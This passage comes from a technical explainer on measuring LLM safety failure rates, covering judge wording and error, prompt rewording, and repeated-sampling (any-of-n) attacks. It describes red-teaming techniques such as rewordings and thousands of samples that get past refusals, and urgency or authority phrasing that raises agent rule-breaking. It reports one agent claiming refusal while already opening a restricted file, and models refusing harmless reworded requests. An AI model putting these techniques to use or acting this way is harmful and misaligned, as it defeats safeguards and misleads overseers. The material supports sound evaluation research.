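Most of the movement came from surface wording. Three versions that asked for claim-by-claim assessment by an expert gave DeepSeek V3 rates of 15.3%, 13.3% and 33.3%. The strictest version called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", and another called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". It is hard to predict from these phrases which version would be stricter.

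The harmful rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points when only the seed changed. These requests made up a quarter of the benchmark, so this was enough to move the overall rate by about 10 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. Zhang suggests that copyright responses are open to interpretation, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. The rate for chemical and biological requests moved by 4.3 points, which is large compared with its average of 5.5%.

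DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 versions, so large differences between models persisted despite the rewording. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less stable. Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so the results can't show which version is most accurate. But they do show that the same responses could get a rate of 13% in one evaluation and 37% in another.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

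A judge's verdicts usually change much less when the instructions stay the same and the temperature is low. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) repeatedly asked 11 models at temperature zero which of two responses was safer. Most models were almost perfectly consistent, but the results from Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o changed by 3.1% to 5.7% between runs.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared several kinds of repetition using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across five runs with the same instructions, kappa was 0.89 near temperature zero and 0.39 at temperature 0.7. With reworded instructions and the temperature still near zero, it averaged 0.40 across eight kinds of judgement. For people who followed the reworded instructions, it was 0.80. The models were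 judging qualities such as accuracy and clarity, so the figures may not apply to safety, but the importance of wording fits Zhang's results.

A judge's verdicts can also be consistent but wrong. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant copied responses and changed each copy only by adding an apology at the start. A good judge should rate the two versions equally safe, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic one almost every time. Running this judge again would repeat the mistake. If a model tends to apologise before it complies, this judge could miss many of its failures.

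### Why judge errors inflate low rates

False alarms make up a larger share of the measured failure rate as real failures become rarer. The table shows the size of this effect for a judge that mislabels 5% of safe responses and 5% of unsafe ones.

| True failure rate | Average measured rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 0% | 5.0% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is about 51 times too high. The judge also obscures most of the difference between systems. Reducing failures from 1% to 0.1% prevents nine-tenths of them, but lowers the measured rate only from 5.9% to 5.1%.

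An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. The true rate is the measured rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that is (5.09 − 5) / (95 − 5), which gives the correct 0.1%. But when failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the evaluator assumes 4.5% instead of the actual 5%, the corrected rate is 0.65%, more than six times the true rate.

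Taking a majority of several verdicts on each response can reduce judging errors. If three judges each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, their majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and the measured rate falls from 5.1% to 0.8%. Unlike a majority vote over several responses, this doesn't discard rare failures, because all the verdicts concern the same response. Three calls to one judge may repeat the same mistake, however, so it is better to use different judges or different wordings. Subasic and colleagues found that combining verdicts from several wordings made the results more stable. A selective version achieved 86% of the full gain in robustness at about twice the cost of a single verdict, compared with five times for using every wording on every response.

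When the failure rate is very low, people can check just the responses that the judge flags. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are unsafe. The judge in the table would flag about 509 responses, including nine or ten of the unsafe ones. But the judge may miss more failures than the evaluator thinks. If someone read 500 of the unflagged responses and found nothing unsafe, up to about 0.6% of all unflagged responses, or 57 failures, could still be unsafe at 95% confidence.

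## What does rewording the prompt do to the rate?

People ask for the same thing in many ways, but most safety benchmarks include only one wording of each request. Zhang's experiment showed how much a judge's verdicts can depend on the wording of its instructions, and a tested model may be just as sensitive to the wording of a request. Rewording widens the distribution D, so it can change the failure rate itself.

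An evaluator who tests several wordings can report the average, which is the share of all responses that are unsafe, or the union, which is the share of requests that get an unsafe response in at least one wording. If each request is tested once in each of five wordings and fails in exactly one, the average is 20% and the union is 100%. Studies of rewording can seem to contradict each other when one reports an average and another reports a union.

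### How evaluators make rewordings

In back-translation, software translates a request into another language and back. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used Google Translate with languages very different from English, such as Japanese, Finnish and Arabic. It kept the first result that differed visibly from the original but shared enough characters with it to suggest the same meaning. Translation software doesn't refuse harmful text, which makes it useful for safety tests, though it can garble a sentence.

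A language model writes more natural rewordings and can follow instructions about what to change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) instructs the model to change the words and sentence structure but keep the meaning, intent and sentiment. One version of the instructions also specifies a tone. However, the model may refuse. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the model refused to reword only 31 of 53,966 ordinary benchmark questions. Angell and colleagues lost 4 of their 313 harmful requests this way, all about biosecurity, even though their model, xAI's Grok-3, refused such tasks less often than comparable models. Losing four requests hardly affects an average, but these may be the requests where a failure would matter most.

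Templates put fixed text around an unchanged request. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) put short Korean phrases before each request to make it sound, for example, polite or urgent. Because the added words stay the same, an evaluator can compare their effect across many requests, but the results may hold only for those exact words.

### Is it still the same request?

Rewording a prompt can change the request. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists common ways this happens. A request for a single example may become a request for a list, or the intended reader may change from a child to a graduate student. A question about how to do something may become a question about why it is dangerous, which would make many harmful requests harmless.

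The usual way to check that a rewording keeps the prompt's meaning is to show both versions to another language model. *Same Question, Different Answers* asks the model whether people could use the two interchangeably. A second judge may add little. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the second judge rejected only 1–2% of the rewordings that the first had accepted. Of the 68 such rejections in two sets, only 9 were of rewordings with a different intent. The judges disagreed far more often about rewordings that the first had rejected, so a strict filter can discard many good ones.

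A check that takes less work converts each sentence into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025), experts found that reworded database questions kept their meaning when the similarity was above 0.6. That threshold may not suit harmful requests, where one word such as "prevent" can reverse the intent even if the rest of the sentence is unchanged.

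People can catch subtler changes. An exam question in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) asked for two terms that describe weather. Both annotators objected to a reworded answer option because it gave descriptions instead of terms, even though the rewording was otherwise correct.

The test results can also expose a bad rewording. *FormInv* (2026) reworded mathematical statements and excluded 11 faulty items. In some, the rewording had added "if and only if" to a theorem that holds in only one direction, so models that called it false were right. Nearly every model tends to fail faulty items like these. A safety evaluator could likewise look for rewordings that every model answers after refusing the original, but should read them before deleting them, since the models may share a real weakness.

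### Which wordings do people use?

With several wordings per request, the target rate becomes

p = Σᵣ w(r) Σ_f π(f | r) p(r, f)

Here w(r) is the share of use that consists of request r, π(f | r) is the share of people making that request who choose wording f, and p(r, f) is the failure probability for that wording. An evaluator who takes an unweighted average over five wordings sets π to 20% for each. That gives the target rate only if people use the five equally often or the failure probability doesn't depend on the wording.

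The choice of π can change the measured rate a great deal. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, varying how explicitly they stated their aim. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B received each version eight times. It complied at least once with 52.6% of the least explicit versions, 11.0% of the middle ones and 1.9% of the most explicit ones. If π puts 10% of requests in the least explicit wording, 60% in the middle one and 30% in the most explicit one, the overall rate is about 12%. If the proportions are 60%, 30% and 10%, it is about 35%.

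A set of rewordings is a sample only if the evaluator has defined the population it comes from. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their five forms are not a sample of any defined population, so an average over them describes only those five forms. Angell and colleagues' rewordings come from an identifiable source, the lists Grok-3 writes in reply to one instruction, but people may phrase their requests quite differently.

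Angell and colleagues also used their 7,725 rewordings to test whether results from 30% of them could predict the worst failure probabilities in the other 70%. The predictions worked well, but the rewordings were split at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The test is therefore stronger evidence for predicting failures on new wordings of familiar requests than on new requests.

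For a chatbot already in use, recorded conversations are probably the best guide to π. For a new product, the evaluator has to assume a mix of wordings and should report it.

### 370 requests in five forms

Zhou and colleagues used five forms of each of 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks: the original English, a back-translated paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with some phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write the indirect questions and relied mostly on translation software for the other three new forms.

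Five models responded to the same 1,850 prompts at temperature zero, with a limit of 256 tokens per response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response gave operationally useful harmful content. The table shows the share of unsafe responses.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed English and Chinese | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
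| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

Averaged over the models, the rate ranges from 7.9% for indirect questions to 12.5% for Chinese, with the original at 12.4%. Zhou and colleagues compared each new form with the original for each model. Of the 20 differences, six were statistically significant, and five of those were decreases. The only significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 requests became unsafe and 2 became safe. The tests could easily have missed moderate effects, because few requests changed in most comparisons.

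Some of the decreases may not mean the model became more careful. When Gemini 2.5 Pro got the requests in Chinese, its unsafe responses fell from 14.9% to 7.8%, but its refusals also fell, from 71.4% to 58.6%. At least a third of its Chinese responses therefore neither refused nor gave useful harmful content, compared with about 14% of its responses to the original requests. Zhou and colleagues mention that the token limit may have cut off some answers before they reached the harmful part. DeepSeek-V3's decrease on indirect questions is easier to interpret because its refusals rose from 77.3% to 85.7%.

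The averages changed little, but the requests that failed often differed between forms. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests got a safe response in their original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form.

To check whether chance could explain this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. No request went from safe to unsafe, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in their text. Larsen's greedy tests had many more flips, but Larsen used three labels and a judge that sampled at temperature 1.0. The repeated requests are good evidence that wording caused the changes in GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, but Zhou and colleagues didn't run them on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most newly unsafe requests.

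### Is a single wording optimistic?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing only the original wording gives an "optimistic" estimate. Their published rates, averaged over the five forms, support this conclusion for some targets but not others.

| Model | Original | Average of five forms | Union of five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
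| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

For three of the five models, the original prompt has a higher failure rate than the average across the five forms. Over all five models, the failure rate averages 12.4% for the original and 10.9% for the five forms together. If people used the five forms equally often and asked once each, testing only the original would slightly overstate the failure rate.

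The union is higher than the original rate for every model, but it includes the original wording, and adding more wordings can never lower it. If every wording of every request had an independent 2% chance of failing, the union would be about 10% with 5 wordings, 40% with 25 and 87% with 100, while the average stayed at 2%. A union is therefore hard to interpret without the number of wordings, and two unions are comparable only if they come from the same set of wordings.

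Zhou and colleagues also compare the union with the worst single form, and find gaps of 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points. All five confidence intervals exclude zero, but this gap can't be negative either, and it is positive whenever some request fails in another form but not in the worst one. The sizes of the gaps are more informative because they depend on how much the failures of different forms overlap. If failures were independent across forms, the unions would be between 26% and 58%. They are actually 12% to 28%, so many of the same requests must fail in several forms.

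Judge errors also add up when one flagged response is enough to count a request as a failure. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each safe response, it would flag at least one of five safe responses for 4.9% of requests. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o check 250 responses, one judge flagged 21 as unsafe and the other flagged 19, but only 14 were flagged by both. Repeated runs of the original prompt suggest that random judging errors were rare, but a judge could still make different mistakes on different wordings.

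On average, testing one form of the prompt exposes 53% of the requests that fail under at least one of the study's five forms, and testing three exposes 85%. Zhou and colleagues suggest budgeting for roughly three forms. Five forms reach 100% only because the study used five, and all these percentages would fall if a sixth exposed new failures.

The union can still be the right quantity to measure when the concern is a persistent user, who needs only one wording to work. Testing only the original wording understates the risk from such a user. But five wordings written in advance poorly approximate someone who reads each refusal before trying again.

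### The worst of 25 rewordings

Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 for 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and estimated each rewording's failure probability, using a method for measuring rare failures. The failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude, even though they hadn't instructed Grok-3 to find wordings that would get past a model's refusals.

For one of two example requests chosen at random, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated failure probability of 0.000013% with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording, about two million times higher. For the same request, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 0.000093% to 19%.

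These examples compare one original with the highest of 25 estimates, which exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. If the original and the 25 rewordings were interchangeable, one of the rewordings would still be the worst of the 26 about 96% of the time. Picking the highest estimate also biases the rate upwards, just as choosing the best checkpoint biases it downwards. If all 25 rewordings truly failed 1% of the time and an evaluator drew 100 responses to each, the highest measured rate would average a little over 3%.

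Angell and colleagues checked for the second problem by sampling new responses. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 responses to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful response.

| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

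Using new responses removes the effect of lucky estimates, so the differences between wordings are real. But the right-hand column still describes rewordings selected for being the worst. It applies to someone who can search many wordings and repeat the most effective one a hundred times, and overstates the risk from a person who asks once in their own words.

For some requests, the average also rises a lot. In the Llama example, one rewording fails 28% of the time, so the average over the 25 is at least 1.1%, even if the other 24 never fail. That is more than 80,000 times the original's failure probability, so an evaluator who tested only the original wording would have missed nearly all the risk.

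A benchmark's average can stay stable despite changes this large. Suppose each request has 26 possible wordings, only one of which is dangerous, and the benchmark uses one wording picked at random. It will understate a request's average failure probability 25 times out of 26 and overstate it 26-fold the other time. Over thousands of requests, these errors roughly cancel.

Very small probabilities also contribute little to an average. An increase from one in ten million to one in ten thousand is a thousandfold change but adds only 0.01 percentage points. A single greedy response usually wouldn't show even an increase from almost zero to 14%.

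### When the average stays put

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, tested whether their results depended on wording and found no clear shift. In their benchmark, ProtectionBench, models choose which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog standing safely in shallow water or an e-book reader that has fallen in beside it. None of the prompts are harmful requests. They measured how often models chose the person or animal at low risk over the object about to be damaged. They measure this in the same way as a failure rate, but don't treat the choice as necessarily wrong.

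Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded each of the 285 prompts once and had to keep every fact, every number and the order of the two options. Two judges checked the rewordings, and 262 passed. Li and colleagues tested four models on these 262, with four responses per prompt. The share of responses that put the low-risk subject first changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points. The share of prompts with at least one such response in four changed by between −5.7 and 0 points.

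All eight confidence intervals include zero, but they don't all rule out a sizeable change. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the interval for the change in the response rate runs from −6.3 to +0.3 points, which makes a large increase unlikely. For Jev 1.13, it runs from −22 to +10 points. Li and colleagues say that their check doesn't cover arbitrary rewording.

Li and colleagues' result agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that most averages hardly changed. Neither study contradicts Angell and colleagues, who looked at individual requests and selected the worst wordings. If Li and colleagues had counted prompts where either wording produced the subject-first choice, the rate would have been at least as high as with the original wording alone.

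Karne's average moved much more, probably because the rewordings all changed the requests in the same direction. Swapping synonyms or reordering a sentence might make one request look more dangerous and another less so, and the effects can cancel. Making every request more explicit gives the model a stronger sign of harm in all of them. A benchmark written in a consistently plain style could therefore have a failure rate that is stable under light paraphrasing but far from the rate for people who write differently. Gemma-4-31B complied at least once with 9.3% of the requests in their original wording, close to the 11.0% for Karne's middle version.

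### Agents with tools

Kim adapted 52 harmful tasks into Korean and wrote each in six forms. The neutral form was the bare task. Each of the others added a polite phrase, an indirect phrase, an appeal to a superior's authority, a claim of urgency, or an offer to take responsibility. Three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models attempted every version three times at temperature 0.7, with and without access to simulated tools.

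Kim measured a failure rate of zero for every model and form when the models had no tools, but models with tools sometimes broke the safety rules of the simulated environment.

| Form | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Polite | 1.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Indirect | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Authority | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Urgency | 5.8% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
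| Responsibility | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

The zero without tools is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Kim's scorer checked the model's actions when it had tools, but without tools it only searched the response for phrases that signal compliance or refusal. Zhou and colleagues found that a similar phrase-matching rule missed most of the unsafe responses in their own data. What a model says can also differ from what it does. In one of Kim's episodes, Qwen3-8B said it could not carry out the request but had already opened a restricted file.

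The urgency form has the highest failure rate for all three models, but this doesn't isolate the effect of urgent language. That form also included an instruction to leave procedural checks until later, and each harmful request had a label, visible to the model, naming its form. Kim therefore ran a second experiment in which the urgent phrase included an instruction to keep to the required procedures, and compared it with a calm phrase of similar length. The failure rates with the urgent and calm phrases were 7.7% and 2.6% for the 8B model, 5.1% and 1.9% for the 14B model, and 8.3% and 6.4% for the 32B model.

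None of these differences is statistically significant, though the test had little chance of detecting one. For the 8B and 14B models, only three of the 52 tasks had different failure rates under the two phrases. All three had higher rates under urgency, but a test on three tasks can't give a p-value below 0.25. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether urgency alone increases unsafe actions.

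Failure rates also differed between neutral wordings. Qwen3-32B broke the rules in 5.1% of episodes with the bare request, and in 6.4% and 9.0% with two different calm introductions. In the second experiment, it failed on 12 of the 52 tasks under the worst single form and on 21 under at least one of four forms. As in Zhou and colleagues' results, different wordings exposed failures on different requests. However, Kim's models sampled their answers, so some of the nine extra tasks may have been added only because the model had more tries.

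### When the request itself has changed

A rewording can inflate the measured failure rate if it turns a harmful request into a harmless one, which the model then rightly answers. Zhou and colleagues' judge rated 92–94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions as preserving the intent, compared with 82.4% of the indirect questions.

The effect on the measured rate depends on how the judge defines a failure. Suppose a model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a benchmark, but a rewording makes 18 of them harmless and the model answers those. A judge that counts every answer as a failure gives a rate of 18%, while one that counts only answers useful for the original harmful purpose gives 0%. With the second judge, making requests harmless can also hide failures. If the model would have failed on 20% of the original requests, and only 82 of the 100 still ask for anything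 harmful, the measured rate falls to about 16%.

This may partly explain why indirect questions had the lowest average failure rate in Zhou and colleagues' study. When they counted only forms that preserved the intent, the union for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and it didn't change for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. Changed intent therefore explains little of the union. However, the same judge assessed both intent and harm, so its mistakes on the two may be related.

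Angell and colleagues did not formally check whether the rewordings kept the intent of the original requests, though they describe them as generally equivalent. Some of their published examples drop important content. One request asked for help with an assault, but its rewording mentions only a physical confrontation. Differences like this could explain part of the change in failure probability for some requests, in either direction.

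Karne addressed the problem by grading every answer against the original request. The model refused 344 requests in their most explicit version but answered them in a less explicit one, and 297 of these got at least one answer that two separate graders both rated harmful. So answers to harmless questions can't explain most of the increase.

An evaluator can also deliberately change a request's meaning to see how much that affects the failure rate. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of unnecessary refusals, created three levels of rewording. The first keeps every entity, event and action in the original, the second may drop one of them, and the third may drop any number. If a model's failure rate stays the same at the first level but rises at the second, the missing content is a more likely cause than the phrasing.

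### Harmless requests

Rewording can also make a model refuse something harmless. Zhou and colleagues put 250 safe prompts from the benchmark XSTest through the same procedure. The share answered in the original form but refused in at least one other was 6.0% for each GPT model, 10.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The models' refusals thus seem sensitive to wording for both safe and harmful requests. Like the figures for newly unsafe requests, these count changes in only one direction, so they don't show that rewording raised the average refusal rate.

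In Kim's study, the average for harmless tasks did change. Qwen3-8B completed 11.5% of them when the request was neutral and 94.2% when the user offered to take responsibility. Its perfect safety record on neutrally worded harmful requests may therefore be partly due to how little it did under that wording. That can't be the whole explanation, since it broke the rules in only 0.6% of harmful episodes when the user offered to take responsibility.

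A model that refused anything with unusual phrasing would do very well on reworded harmful requests but be frustrating to use. Evaluators can detect this by rewording harmless requests in the same way, preferably requests on similar topics. Kim paired each harmful task with a related harmless one and put both in the same six forms. For example, stealing private files was paired with writing a checklist to prevent data leaks.

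## Should one failure in many tries count as a failure?

An evaluator who sends the same request several times, reworded or not, often gets both safe and unsafe responses. The evaluator then needs a rule for combining them into a single result for the request, and the choice of rule can change the failure rate by a factor of 60 or more.

Suppose a prompt gets an unsafe response with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Evaluators use four main rules:

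- The mean rate is the share of all responses that are unsafe. On average it equals p, however many responses the evaluator collects.
- The any-of-n rate counts the prompt as a failure if at least one of n responses is unsafe. Each response is safe with probability 1 − p, so all n are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one is unsafe with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.
- A majority vote counts the prompt as a failure if more than half of the responses are unsafe. With five responses, the probability is 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵.
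- A repeat rule counts the prompt as a failure only if all k responses are unsafe, which has probability pᵏ.

Under an any-of-n rule, the evaluator counts a prompt as failed if at least one of n tries fails, then averages over the benchmark. If each try fails independently with probability p, the prompt's any-of-n failure rate is close to n × p while n × p is small, then levels off toward 100%. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has an any-of-n rate of 9.6% with 10 tries, 50% with 69 and 99% with 459.

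### Two models that both fail 1% of the time

Model A fails 1% of the time on each of 100 prompts. Model B always fails on one prompt and never fails on the other 99. The table gives the average result under each rule, assuming that model A's greedy response to every prompt is safe.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 1% | 1% |
| One greedy response | 0% | 1% |
| Any of 5 | 4.9% | 1% |
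| Any of 100 | 63% | 1% |
| Majority of 5 | 0.001% | 1% |
| Both of 2 | 0.01% | 1% |

Model B gets 1% under every rule because its behaviour on each prompt never varies. Model A looks far safer than model B under greedy decoding, a majority vote or the repeat rule, and far more dangerous under any-of-100. An evaluator could favour either model just by choosing the rule.

### Why the average probability gives the wrong answer

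Model B's failure rate over 100 tries is 1%, but putting only its mean rate of 1% into the any-of-n formula would predict 63%. The prediction is wrong because a prompt can count as a failure only once. With 100 responses to each prompt, both models give about 100 unsafe responses in total, but model A's are spread over about 63 prompts, while model B's all come from the same one.

Applying the formula to the average p overstates the any-of-n rate whenever prompts have different failure probabilities and n is at least 2. Because (1 − p)ⁿ is convex (its graph curves upwards), its average over the prompts is higher than its value at the average p, so the true share of prompts with no failure is higher than the formula gives. The function pᵏ is also convex, so using the average p understates the result of the repeat rule.

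An example in Milletarì and Kundu's *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows both errors, though it concerns successes instead of failures. An agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task, which makes up three-quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on another, which makes up the rest, so its average success rate is 35%. Applied to that average, the formulas give an 88% chance of at least one success in five attempts at the same task and a 0.5% chance of five successes. Calculating the chances for each task separately and then taking their weighted average gives 75% and 8.2%.

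The average failure rate is the right number to use if every attempt involves a new, randomly chosen prompt. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of failing with either model, so the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 63% for both. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates this case from repeated attempts at one request. With model B, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 users, each making one random request, gets an unsafe response, but only a 1% chance that a single user does after trying the same random request 100 times.

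### Estimating a thousand tries from a hundred

An evaluator who has collected N responses to a prompt, of which c were unsafe, can estimate the any-of-n rate for any n up to N without knowing p. The estimate is the chance that n responses picked at random from the N include an unsafe one:

1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of 10 responses were unsafe, the any-of-5 estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Milletarì and Kundu use the equivalent formula for successes, and it is correct on average. Putting the measured rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 67%, and this method underestimates the any-of-5 rate on average.

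The bias can be much larger when n is larger than N. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 responses to each of model A's prompts (N = 100) and wants the any-of-1,000 rate (n = 1,000). About 37 prompts will show no failures, so the evaluator will estimate their failure probability as zero. The predicted rate for the whole benchmark will be about 63%, but the true rate is above 99.99%. Noisy per-prompt estimates therefore make the predicted rate too low, which is the opposite of the error from using one average for all prompts.

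Feng and colleagues deal with both problems in a method called SABER. They assume that the failure probabilities of the prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). The number of failures in n tries then follows a beta-binomial distribution. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, so a prompt with no failures in 100 tries counts as evidence of a low probability but not of zero. Under this model, the any-of-N rate is

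1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function that most statistics software can compute. The next table applies this formula to two beta distributions with a mean of 1% and compares them with models A and B.

| How the 1% is spread over prompts | Any of 100 | Any of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time (model A) | 63% | 100% |
| Beta distribution, α = 1, β = 99 | 50% | 99% |
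| Beta distribution, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 22% | 50% |
| One prompt in 100 always fails (model B) | 1% | 1% |

In the third row, about half the prompts fail less than once in 10,000 tries, so even 10,000 tries leave many of them without a failure. When the number of tries, N, is large, the share of prompts with no failure is proportional to N^−α. Ten times as many tries cut that share by 90% if α is 1, but by only 21% if α is 0.1. Feng and colleagues' formula therefore implies that a small α makes risk grow slowly, although they write in one passage that it makes risk grow quickly.

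One test of SABER used 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. It compared predictions made from 100 tries per request with the measured any-of-1,000 rate, which is the share of requests where at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds. SABER's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. The simpler method, which puts each request's measured rate into the formula, was off by an average of 12.04 points, and its predictions were never too high. In one case, the measured rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method predicted 77.2%.

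That is good evidence for extrapolating tenfold. Extrapolating much further depends more on the assumed shape of the distribution. A beta distribution gives no prompt a failure probability of exactly zero, so it predicts that every prompt will eventually fail, which is wrong for 99 of model B's prompts. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with an extra parameter for the share of prompts that never fail. But a prompt with no failures in 100 tries could have any failure probability from zero to about 3%, so 100 tries may not be enough to estimate that share well.

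### 313 requests with 10,000 answers each

Angell and colleagues measured what happens over many tries instead of predicting it. They tested four other open models the same way as Llama-3.1-8B, using the 313 harmful requests undisguised. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | Any of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
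| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy test barely separates the last four models, which answered between one and five of the 313 requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples, their rates range from 17.9% to 74.0%. The models' order can also depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples. A user seeking a harmful answer would therefore have a better chance with Qwen if they gave up after a few hundred tries, but with Llama if they kept going.

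Few people will try 10,000 times by hand, which would take about three weeks at one request a minute for eight hours a day. A program could do it much faster, and nobody can block a person who runs an open model on their own computer. But that person could also alter the model to weaken its refusals, which would probably be easier than waiting for a rare answer.

Angell and colleagues are more concerned with scale. If 10,000 people each send Llama-3.1-8B the same request once, the any-of-10,000 rate measures the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer, but not how many do.

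### One false alarm is enough

False alarms add up over many answers, just as they do over several wordings. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 10,000. The mean rate is then 0.01%, close to the true rate of zero. But with 10,000 answers per request, the judge flags at least one answer to 63% of requests. That share would be 9.5% if the judge wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 100,000, and nearly 100% if it flagged 1 in 1,000. Few evaluators could rule out such errors in advance, because showing that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 safe answers with no mistakes.

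The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that false alarms explain only a small part of the 74.0%. The same judge scored all five models and flagged something for only 17.9% of Olmo's requests. If its false-alarm rate were the same for every request, that rate could be at most about 1 in 50,000. If the same limit applied to Llama-3.1-8B, at least 68% of requests would still have had a truly harmful answer. This is only a rough check, because a judge can make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

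For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for thousands of responses that a judge of the same kind had flagged as harmful, and the labelers rated a substantial share of them harmless. Most of the responses came from attacks, which can produce strange text that a judge misclassifies, but the study also included plain requests sampled many times. Schwinn and colleagues argue that false alarms account for part of the reported success of attacks that draw many samples.

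*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* corrected its any-of-n rates for this problem. Some rates fell considerably, but repeated sampling still produced far more successes than single answers did, mainly because most successful requests had several flagged answers. Several flags are stronger evidence than one, unless the judge makes the same mistake on every answer to a request.

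Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. With 10,000 answers per request and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, requiring at least three flags reduces the share of wrongly counted requests from 63% to 8%. But it discards 92% of the requests that really fail once in 10,000 tries, because real failures at that rate produce as many flags as the false alarms do. Having people read the flagged answers is better. They can stop at the first truly harmful one for each request, so confirming the Llama result could take as few as 232 readings.

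### Requiring a failure to repeat

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter rule that counts an attack as successful only if all k judgements are "harmful". In their tests, raising k from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge's randomness.

This rule can also hide real failures. If a judge recognises a harmful answer 90% of the time, independently on each reading, all ten readings will flag it only 35% of the time, though a majority of the ten will almost always flag it.

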